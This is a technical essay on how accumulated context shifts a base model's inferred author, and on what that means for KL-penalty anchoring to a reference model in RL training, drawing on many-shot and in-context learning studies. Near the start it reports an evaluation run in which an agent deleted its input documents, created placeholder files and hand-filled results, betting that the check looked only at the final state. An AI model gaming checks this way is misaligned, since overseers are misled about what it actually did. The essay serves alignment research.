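# How long accumulated context shifts a base model toward a different author, and what this means for KL anchoring

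## The reference model, the audit and the text it is later asked to continue

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and a longer text results from drawing one token, appending it and running the model again. A *base model* is a language model that has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Nobody has yet tuned it into an assistant. Its probability for a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

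$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The *prefix*, $x_{<t}$, is all the text before the token being predicted. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its predictions vary with the prefix, partly because the prefix contains evidence about what kind of author wrote it.

Developers turn base models into assistants through further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on demonstrations of the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model, now called the *policy*, on its own responses instead of demonstrations. A judge gives each response a numerical reward, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored well. The judge may be a reward model (a second network trained on human comparisons of responses) or a program that checks the result. A *trajectory* is the whole text of one RL episode,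 including any user messages or program output that the policy receives.

Either kind of judge can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against maximizing a learned reward alone because the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Checking programs have errors too. For *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, Ivison, Yin and colleagues had a strong language model inspect 14,601 generated training tasks. It flagged 76.4% of them as having tests too weak to confirm that the agent had done the work, and the team repaired or dropped nearly all of these before the final training runs. In one evaluation run, the trained 9-billion-parameter model deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files under the same names and filled in the invoice table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked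 only the final state. That run scored zero, but a weaker test could have rewarded it. When a person or a model judges an argument, the corresponding error is to accept a false but persuasive claim, and RL will make such claims more frequent wherever they score higher than true ones.

One remedy is to hold the policy close to a fixed *reference model* that the developer already believes to be honest. A base model is a plausible choice because no judge ever rewarded it for being convincing, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the base model as the anchor in its objective. In practice, the reference is more often a later checkpoint. Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RL from human feedback (RLHF), that it is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint.

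### The objective, token by token

With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $r$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the standard objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the expected log ratio of the two models' probabilities on text that the policy wrote:

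$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. The penalty is large when the policy gives high probability to text that is improbable under the reference, and text that the policy never generates adds nothing to it.

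How much protection this gives depends on the reference. Lambert derives that the policy that maximizes the objective is the reference reweighted by reward, $\pi_\star(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one true and one false, the judge scores the false one 0.3 higher, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference's odds on the false answer by $e^3$, or about 20. If the reference gives the false answer 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it about 17% of the time, and if the reference gives it 20% of the time, the optimal policy gives it about 83% of the time. Any honesty the penalty contributes therefore comes from the reference's behavior in the contexts where training evaluates it.

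That point is easy to miss in the compact formula, where both models appear to see only the prompt. Both write left to right, so the probability of a response factors into next-token probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Taking the expectation over the policy's text gives the chain rule for KL:

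$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

At token $t$, the reference model conditions on the prompt and everything the policy has already generated. It does not generate a response of its own. In the sample code in Lambert's chapter, for example, the policy generates a full sequence, each model makes one pass over those tokens, and the program subtracts the two sets of log-probabilities.

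Implementations differ in where they put the KL estimate, and the choice affects what a policy can learn about its own prefixes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives the gradients for the two usual placements. If the penalty goes into the reward, its sum over the whole trajectory multiplies every token's gradient, so an early token gets credit for leading to a prefix that makes later penalties smaller. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, puts an estimate of the penalty directly into the loss. Each term then adjusts only the probability of its own token given the prefix, so earlier tokens get no credit for reducing later penalties. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that this gives a biased version of the true KL gradient. In its on-policy experiments, which trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters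 on mathematics, the unbiased version (the plain log ratio, placed in the reward) produced better models.

### Two queries to one set of weights

The natural way to check a reference model's honesty before relying on it is a *short-prompt audit*, in which a developer asks the model brief questions with little or no preceding text, samples answers and counts the false ones. Let $h(c)$ be the probability that the reference continues a context $c$ honestly. The audit estimates the average of $h(x)$ over short prompts $x$, but training relies on $h(x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is drawn from the policy and may be many thousands of tokens long. The definition of a language model doesn't tie these two quantities together, because the model can have a different next-token distribution for every prefix.

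In a short example exchange, a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, and the truthful reply begins with "No".

| | Query in the audit | Query in training |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the reply | The question alone | Nineteen earlier questions, nineteen long and confident replies to them (several of them false), then the same question |
| Writer of the earlier replies | There are none | The policy |
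| Next token at issue | "No" or "Yes" | "No" or "Yes" |
| Use of the probability | An estimate of the reference's honesty | A charge on the policy for the word it chose |

The question and the weights are the same in both columns, but the reference may give "Yes" a very different probability in each. *A Comedy of Estimators* uses a toy model, only as a test case for gradients, that can illustrate this with numbers. The model generates strings of zeros and ones, and the reference's probability of a one is $\sigma(\tilde a+\tilde b\,c)$, where $c$ counts the ones so far and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a one represents a false statement, and $\tilde a=-3$ and $\tilde b=0.5$ (illustrative values, not fitted to any real model), an audit from the empty prefix correctly finds falsehoods 4.7% of the time. After six ones, the same reference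 gives the next falsehood a probability of 50%, and after ten, 88%. For a policy that writes only ones, the KL divergence from the reference is about 3.0 nats at the first one, 0.7 at the seventh and 0.1 at the eleventh.

The chain rule also partly answers this worry. The per-token penalties add up to the log ratio for the whole trajectory given the prompt alone, so a policy cannot reach a prefix that is improbable under the reference without incurring a penalty for switching authors along the way. But this constrains only the total, not the penalty for any particular false statement, and an audit that scores brief answers does not estimate how probable a long, dishonest trajectory is under the reference.

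The two queries can differ in three ways, which often occur together. The most obvious is length. Ivison and colleagues allow prompts of up to 2,048 tokens and responses of up to 65,536, including tool output, so by the end of the longest trajectories the prompt makes up at most about 3% of the context. They use no reference model, but anyone who added one to such a recipe would be querying it on contexts that long.

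The reference model also has to continue text that the policy wrote, which differs from what the reference would have written. The policy's text can have a recognizable style. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent work, observes that optimizing purely on model-generated responses tends to converge on "model-like" patterns, which are often verbose or formulaic. The model's developers included human-written responses partly to counter this.

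The reference model may also have been trained on little text of this kind. Lambert's examples of over-optimized output include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer. If a base model was trained before the policy existed, its training data cannot include the policy's writing, though it may include the output of similar models.

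A context's length, its author and its unfamiliarity to the reference model can vary separately. A novel is long, but it may still be familiar because a base model is trained on many novels. A two-sentence reply from the policy is short, but the reference model didn't write it. If the reference model generates 50,000 tokens of its own, the context becomes long with no change of author, and it may or may not become unfamiliar. An experiment that varies only one of these factors doesn't show the effects of the other two.

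### How common the anchor is now

How common KL anchoring is depends on the kind of training. For RLHF with a reward model, Lambert writes that a KL penalty toward a reference model is the most popular form of regularization and appears in most implementations as of 2026. *GVPO++* (September 2026) also says that post-training "commonly employs" the KL-regularized objective. For example, *ReviewGuard* (2026) trains a model to assist with peer review, using the frozen model from the preceding training stage as the reference and a KL coefficient of 0.1.

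Reasoning and agent training have largely moved away from the KL penalty toward a reference model. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says that many reasoning recipes have no KL term and that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents. The training reports that can be checked support this. The GLM-5 developers removed the term from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", and Ivison and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.0. Lambert, one of Ivison's co-authors, says in the lecture that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe omitted it. The penalty is also missing from some training on shorter outputs. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (October 2026) sets the KL weight to zero for reasoning of at most 600 tokens. He,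 Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, conclude from the literature that whether to use the reference penalty depends on the task, and that developers can sometimes omit it.

The methods that have replaced it limit a different kind of drift. Large RL runs generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the policy is often several updates ahead of the version that generated the text. The two sets of probabilities then disagree, and training can collapse. GLM-5's reasoning stage discards any token for which the ratio between them is below one half or above two. Ivison and colleagues mask tokens using an estimate of the divergence between the two distributions. Staying close to a recent version of the policy is an old idea in RL. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) tested a KL penalty toward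 the policy from before the current update, doubling or halving the coefficient to keep the divergence near a target, and found that it did worse than clipping the probability ratio. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar penalty, toward the snapshot that generated the data, to stabilize its GRPO baseline in models trained from scratch.

Such limits keep each update small, but they don't bound how far the policy moves from its starting point over hundreds of updates. They also involve no trusted model, so they cannot do the job of an honest reference. He and colleagues try penalizing distance from both the initial model and the current policy, and show that this is equivalent to using a single reference that interpolates between the two. On a helpfulness task, their method had a win rate of 88% over the initial model, compared with 81% for standard training. Because the combined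 reference changes as the policy does, an audit of the initial model would cover only part of it.

On this evidence, the KL penalty is rarest where trajectories are longest, and the mismatch between audit and use matters most to a developer who would restore the penalty there for the sake of honesty. However, those pipelines still use a closely related calculation. GLM-5's last training stage is *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model generates text and a fixed teacher scores every token. The developers use final checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. The training signal at each token is the log ratio of teacher to student probability given the student's prefix. This is the KL penalty's per-token term with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the reference model. Like a reference model, the teacher scores each token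 given text it did not generate.

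## How a base model infers who is writing

The training text of a base model comes from many sources, including encyclopedia editors, novelists, forum users, advertisers and programs that print logs. These sources differ in vocabulary, layout and accuracy. For example, a medical journal and a site that sells supplements tend to answer the same question about a vitamin differently, so a model predicts the next token better if it can tell which kind of source produced the text. Training supplies no labels for this, so the model has to infer the source from the preceding text.

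### Prediction as an average over authors

One way to formalize this is to treat the author as a *latent variable*, a quantity that affects the text but does not appear in it. An author in this sense is a kind of source with stable habits, and it may be a person, a fictional character or a program. Let $p(a)$ be the prior probability of author $a$, roughly the share of the training text that such authors wrote. The prediction for the next token is then an average over authors:

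$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_a p(a\mid x_{<t})\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)$$

The factor $p(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)$ is what author $a$ would write next. The weight $p(a\mid x_{<t})$ is the *posterior*, the probability of author $a$ given the text so far. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior times the probability that $a$ would have written that text:

$$p(a\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;p(a)\prod_{s<t}p(x_s\mid x_{<s},a)$$

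With two authors, $A$ and $B$, dividing one posterior by the other cancels the constant of proportionality, and the logarithm turns the products into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(B\mid x_{\le n})}{p(A\mid x_{\le n})}=\log\frac{p(B)}{p(A)}+\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_s\mid x_{<s},B)}{p(x_s\mid x_{<s},A)}$$

The posterior log odds of $B$ over $A$ are the prior log odds plus one log-likelihood ratio per token. Tokens that $B$ is more likely to write raise the total, and tokens that $A$ is more likely to write lower it.

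A reference model scoring a policy's trajectory may be reading text that matches none of the authors it learned. If the policy draws its tokens from a distribution $q$, the average contribution of a token, given the prefix, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log\frac{p_B}{p_A}\Big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_A)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_B)$$

The odds therefore move toward whichever author is closer to the policy in KL divergence, even if neither is close. Over thousands of tokens, a small difference in fit is enough to put nearly all the probability on $B$ rather than $A$.

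### An invented example with two authors

As an invented example, suppose a model knows only two authors: a careful one with a prior of 0.9999 who states falsehoods 1% of the time, and a persuasive one with a prior of 0.0001 who states falsehoods 60% of the time. On average, each token of the policy's text raises the log odds of the persuasive author by 0.05 nats, so a typical token is about 5% more probable under the persuasive author than under the careful one. The prior log odds of the persuasive author are $\ln(0.0001/0.9999)\approx-9.21$, so the two authors are equally probable after about $9.21/0.05\approx184$ tokens.

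| Tokens read | Log odds of the persuader | Posterior of the persuader | Predicted rate of falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.21 | 0.0001 | 1.0% |
| 100 | −4.21 | 0.015 | 1.9% |
| 150 | −1.71 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 184 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 42% |
| 250 | 3.29 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 300 | 5.79 | 0.997 | 60% |

Evidence about the author accumulates at a constant rate, but the model's behaviour changes unevenly. It barely changes for the first hundred tokens, and then the posterior for the different author climbs from 10% to 90% within 88 tokens. An audit using short prompts would measure a falsehood rate of 1.006% instead of 1%, a difference far too small to detect by sampling answers.

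Lowering the prior on the persuader gives little protection. Making the persuader ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the deficit, which the policy's text makes up in another 46 tokens. By the same arithmetic, a policy that imitates the persuader from the first token accumulates at most 9.2 nats of KL divergence from the base model over the whole trajectory.

True statements can also be evidence of a persuasive author. If persuasive authors favour certain rhetorical turns, 300 tokens of true statements in that style would raise the odds of such an author as much as falsehoods would. The model would then predict falsehoods, because the style and the falsehoods appeared together in its training text.

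Real training text has far more than two kinds of author. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that the prediction error of an optimal Bayesian predictor is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of mixture components and $\tau$ is the context length. One can read this bound as a fixed total loss of $\log N$ nats from not knowing the author in advance, spread over all the tokens. With 10,000 equally likely authors, the total is 9.2 nats, so a few hundred informative tokens can be enough to identify the author.

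### Models that identify a hidden source

According to the survey, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to describe in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, as Bayesian inference. Its latent variable is called a concept, and each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. In a prompt made of separate worked examples, the jump from one example to the next is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's prediction still converges to the right answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept (measured in KL divergence) than the improbable jumps destroy. A text can therefore identify its source even if the text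 as a whole is very improbable.

They trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts, then tested them on prompts of up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens and a 50-token vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85%. When the training text came from a single concept, extra examples made no difference, as the theory predicts, since there was nothing to infer. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside the original five. At this scale, then, they selected among sources learned in training and did not construct new ones. If large models behave similarly, a reference model would treat text from an unfamiliar policy as if it came from the most similar author in its training data.

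Chess allows a test on human data because public game records include the players' Elo ratings, a numerical measure of skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks, of 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks received only the moves. Learning to predict them led the larger network to estimate how good the players were. A linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on that network's internal activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights.

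That estimate also affected play. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, the larger network won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7% when Karvonen began each game with 20 random moves. He suggests that the network inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. He also tried to raise the network's estimate of skill directly, by averaging its activations over games by strong players, subtracting the average over games by weak players, and adding the difference to the activations during play. This raised the win rate after random openings to 43.2%. The same kind of intervention raised the win rate from the normal position only to 72.3%.

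Strange positions alone could explain the drop, but not why pushing the model toward "strong player" helps so much more there. To test whether the model was inferring a weak player, Karvonen applied his probe to 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This is weaker evidence, because he had trained the probe on human games, which don't begin this way.

These networks are base models in the strict sense. The experiment suggests that one of them played below its demonstrated ability because the earlier moves looked like those of weak players. It did not test honesty directly, and 20 moves is a short context.

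### From weak play to false answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex models, describes a similar test with programs. The researchers took 30 problems from a benchmark of short programming tasks and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each. They then asked Codex to solve each of the benchmark's 158 problems with three correct solutions to other problems in the prompt, with three buggy ones, and with no examples. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples. A bug in one function is evidence about the programmer, even though it reveals nothing about how to write a different function. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. In the mixture model, this comment is further evidence about the author and is weighed against the evidence from the code.

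For truthfulness, the most direct early work is *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). No source in the training text is right about everything, so they asked how a model could acquire a general tendency to be truthful. They hypothesized that truthful sources have similar styles and beliefs, so the model can group them into a *persona*, infer from the context whether the current writer belongs to it, and answer accordingly.

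The experiment used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe using only the model's activations on the question predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%, modestly above chance. Fine-tuning had larger effects. Training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised Alpaca's truthfulness on the remaining, unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Control training on two ordinary question-answering datasets gave no improvement. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin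 of error, while untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results are only indirect evidence about in-context drift. Joshi and colleagues also tried placing truthful examples in the context. Ten examples did not substantially increase truthfulness, but twenty did.

Their second experiment shows where such a persona could come from. They trained small transformers on arithmetic by invented agents, each of whom used either the true or the false meaning of an operator. In the first version of the data, some agents were truthful about nearly everything and others about almost nothing. In the second, each agent was truthful about its own separate set of operators. They then tested the model's predictions for agents on an operator those agents had never used in training. With the first version, the model predicted true answers for a truthful agent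 and false answers for an untruthful one. With the second, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it even predicted false answers for the most truthful agent.

Probes also recovered both the true and the false answer from the network's activations, whichever agent was speaking. This suggests that the network computed both answers and that the agent determined which one it output. A reference model that gives false answers after a long dishonest prefix may therefore still represent the true ones. In this toy setting, however, a label named the agent at the start of every equation, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the text. Joshi and colleagues also do not establish which features define the truthful persona. If the features are mostly stylistic, the reference model might still infer a truthful author when a policy writes false claims in the style of a careful source,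 but might fail to do so when the policy writes true claims in the style of an advertisement.

More recent work also predicts how much the context shifts behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) start from the same decomposition into prior odds and evidence. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes-or-no exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. On some runs they also added a vector to the model's activations, built by the same kind of subtraction that Karvonen used for chess skill. The examples acted as accumulating evidence, while the vector acted like a change in the prior, adding roughly the same amount to the log odds whatever the context. A formula with four fitted parameters predicted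 the probability of a persona-consistent answer at held-out vector strengths, with an average correlation of 0.98.

This is the best quantitative support for the additive picture, but it covers only instruction-tuned models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The demonstrations in the context also all showed the same trait, which is more uniform evidence than a policy's reasoning or tool use would supply.

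A comparison of a base model with its tuned version also gives some support for the role of the prior. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviours, but enough in-context examples still brought them back. In the two-author example, this means tuning made the persuader rarer but did not remove it from the mixture, so accumulated context can also shift a supervised fine-tuned reference model toward the persuader.

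### A model's own text as evidence

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the context. When a language model generates text, however, it conditions on the tokens it has sampled just as it does on any others. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses the errors this causes when a sequence model chooses actions. For example, a model might be trained on recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that one. Used as an agent, the model doesn't know where the prize is and picks the left door at random. Once "left" is in its context, it confidently predicts that the prize is behind the left door, because in the recordings the prize was always behind the door the expert chose.

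*Shaking the foundations* calls it a delusion when an agent mistakes its own action for evidence about the task. A base model can do something similar when it writes prose. A writer who gives an exact figure without hedging has often looked it up, so a model that guesses a figure may continue as though the writer had a source.

The paper's remedy is to treat actions as interventions, so that the agent learns from what happens after it opens the door but not from the fact that it opened it. This requires a causal model of how the hidden variable, the actions and the observations relate, and a pretrained language model doesn't come with one. According to the paper, the problem disappears where no hidden variable influences both actions and observations, and many domains may be little affected. The KL penalty uses ordinary conditional probabilities without this correction, so the policy's earlier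 tokens count as full evidence about the author.

How that evidence shifts the posterior depends heavily on whether the model itself or a policy wrote the text. If an exact Bayesian mixture generates its own text, each author's posterior may rise or fall in a particular sample, but its average over samples equals the prior at every length. In the two-author example, the persuader would write about one sample in 10,000, and the chance that its posterior ever reaches one half is at most one in 5,000. The average falsehood rate would stay at 1.006% however long the samples were. None of this is guaranteed for a policy's text, because the policy does not sample from the mixture. Reward can make it produce, on nearly every trajectory, the kind of text that the reference would almost never write.

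The inference may also extend to whether the author is human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers getting useful work from a very capable predictor by giving it a context in which such work would plausibly appear. It notes that the predictor may attribute sufficiently capable text to an AI. In the mixture model, as a text becomes harder for any human to have written, the human authors lose weight and an AI author with a low prior gains it. The predictor then continues the text as it predicts that AI would, and the AI it predicts may be malign. Asking for more capable work means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to this risk. How much it adds depends on the probability the predictor assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing.

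This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to KL anchoring. A policy is an AI, so a reference that attributed its text to an AI would be correct. The harm would come from what the reference predicts an AI author would write. Recent web text contains plenty of ordinary chatbot output, so a model trained on it would not necessarily predict malign text from an AI author, but it might predict text that is less accurate than a good encyclopedia.

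### Whether the inference is really Bayesian

The mixture model describes an ideal predictor, and a neural network only approximates one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test for the difference. Suppose the data are independent draws from one unknown source, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias. After $n$ observed flips, a Bayesian who knows this gives the same probability of heads for the next flip as for one $k$ steps ahead:

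$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})$$

This is the *martingale property*. It implies that flips a model generates itself don't change its prediction on average, because they contain no new information.

Falck and colleagues showed several models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference calculation over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly even on a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text version about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They suggest that small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from the correct calculation, the chance of at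 least one departure in 100 steps is 63%.

The test rules out only a model that treats the sequence as independent draws from one fixed source. A model that allows for the source changing partway through, as sources in ordinary documents do, would also fail, even if its updating were otherwise flawless. The experiments also used small synthetic datasets, and the models are now old. The coin-flip results are mildly reassuring for using a base model as a reference. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closest to the Bayesian standard, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse.

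Xie and colleagues had already found another departure from ideal inference in their synthetic setting, where the order of the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal learner that treated the examples as independent would ignore their order. A good fit to data doesn't show that a model is Bayesian either, because other formulas can fit about as well. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian ones on seven instruction-tuned models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average normalized errors ranged only from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They describe the Bayesian interpretation as compatible with the models' behavior but do not claim to have proved it.

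The concern about a reference model applies if its predictions move toward the kind of author that the accumulated text resembles, even without exact Bayesian updating. The chess, code and persona experiments show this movement. The guarantee about self-generated text is less secure. If a model's own samples shift its predictions on average, as Falck and colleagues observed on longer continuations, a reference could drift even on its own text.

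The token counts in the two-author example are not estimates either. Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence from $N$ examples grows more slowly than $N$, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the same held for tokens, with an invented $\alpha$ of 0.3, the persuader would reach even odds after about 1,700 tokens instead of 184, which is still a small part of a trajectory that may run to 65,000 tokens.

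## How fast behaviour shifts as examples accumulate

Most measurements of how behaviour changes with context length come from *many-shot prompting*. A researcher gives the model hundreds or thousands of worked examples of a task, called *shots*, followed by a new case to complete. The weights stay fixed, so any difference between the answers after 4 shots and after 400 comes from the context. The shots normally all demonstrate the same behaviour, which makes the change easy to measure.

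### Overriding what the model learned in training

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest set of experiments, mostly on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts up to a million tokens. In its test of pretraining biases, the model had to label sentences from financial news as negative, neutral or positive. One version rotated the labels, so that negative sentences were "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative". With few examples in the prompt, the model was much less accurate on the rotated labels than on the ordinary ones. As the number of examples grew toward 2,000, the gap nearly closed.

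With rotated labels, the model's confidence in its answers first dropped, then rose sharply and levelled off. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a few examples may prompt the model to use the wrong skill, an effect that fades as examples accumulate. The mixture-of-authors model also predicts a drop while probability is still shifting from the usual labeller to the unusual one.

Adding examples to the context can change a model's output about as much as training on them. In translation from English into Bemba, where the model's starting score was low, it scored 28.3 with one example, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. With 997 examples in the context it scored 47.2, and fine-tuning on the same 997 examples raised the score to 47.7. Freezing a reference model's weights therefore prevents changes from training, but a long context can still change its output by a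 similar amount.

On competition mathematics, a long list of unsolved problems followed by four solved ones did at least as well as the same problems with human-written solutions. Agarwal and colleagues note that this fits the view that context helps the model locate something it learned in pretraining. If so, a prefix can change a model's behaviour without demonstrating the new behaviour at length.

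More examples sometimes made the output worse. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 125 shots and then declined, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell between 125 and 250 shots. In news summarization, quality declined after 50 examples, and the model occasionally invented dates and times even though the example summaries contained none. Agarwal and colleagues do not have a full explanation for these declines.

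They also checked whether the model's *negative log-likelihood* would have predicted the declines. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a reference answer, so it falls as that probability rises. It didn't rise where accuracy fell. In another test, with competition problems in the context and grade-school problems to solve, accuracy kept improving while the negative log-likelihood barely moved. Their explanation is that a problem has many correct solutions, and the measure tracks the probability of only one.

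Both quantities matter for a reference model. The KL penalty uses the reference's log-probabilities directly, so a negative log-likelihood curve shows how much the policy would be penalised for a particular text. It doesn't show how often the reference would give a true answer when generating text itself. An audit that samples answers measures that frequency, and these experiments show that the two quantities can change separately.

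### Saturation and order

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) studied smaller open models, mainly Llama-2 variants with 7 billion parameters and up to 80,000 tokens of context. On five classification tasks, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token variant by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and some gains continued past 2,000 examples. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, were given between 50 and 3,000 examples of a task with 151 labels, and their accuracy levelled off sooner, quite early in that range. Part of the gain before that point came from learning which labels were allowed.

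Where the curve flattens also depends on the task. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted results from 12 Llama-2 models and found that the first few demonstrations helped most. Additional demonstrations helped arithmetic more than they helped common-sense reasoning or translation.

The order of randomly arranged examples mattered less as their number grew. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Grouping examples by label, however, did more harm as their number grew, lowering the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama-2 variant by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples. A policy's trajectory is closer to the grouped case because text on one subject or in one style tends to come in long runs, so curves measured on shuffled examples may describe it poorly.

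Bertsch and colleagues also restricted the model's attention, which lets it draw on earlier tokens. When processing each example, the model could use only nearby examples and the first block in the context, but it could use all the examples when answering the final question. On a task about banking queries, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of full performance. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit of a long context comes from finding relevant examples when answering.

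Retrieval is a different process from inferring an author. If the model were inferring an author, a run of false claims about medicine would make false claims about history more likely, whereas retrieval would mainly affect questions that resemble the earlier ones. Classification tasks cannot easily separate the two processes because every example concerns the same task, so not all of the gains in these experiments are evidence of a change in author.

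To compare shots with a trajectory, we also have to convert them into tokens. Agarwal and colleagues' 997 translation examples took about 85,000 tokens, and 500 summarization examples took 205,000. Ivison and colleagues allow up to 65,536 tokens for a response, enough for roughly 770 of those translation examples or 160 of the summarization examples. Long trajectories are therefore well within the range where many-shot effects appear, if their text is as informative as those examples.

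### The power law

Researchers often summarize these curves with a *power law*. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated behaviour after $n$ shots. Then

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The constant $K$ is the loss that remains however many examples the model sees, so $p_n$ approaches $e^{-K}$. $C$ is the loss in excess of $K$ after one example. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly this excess shrinks. Doubling the number of examples multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$.

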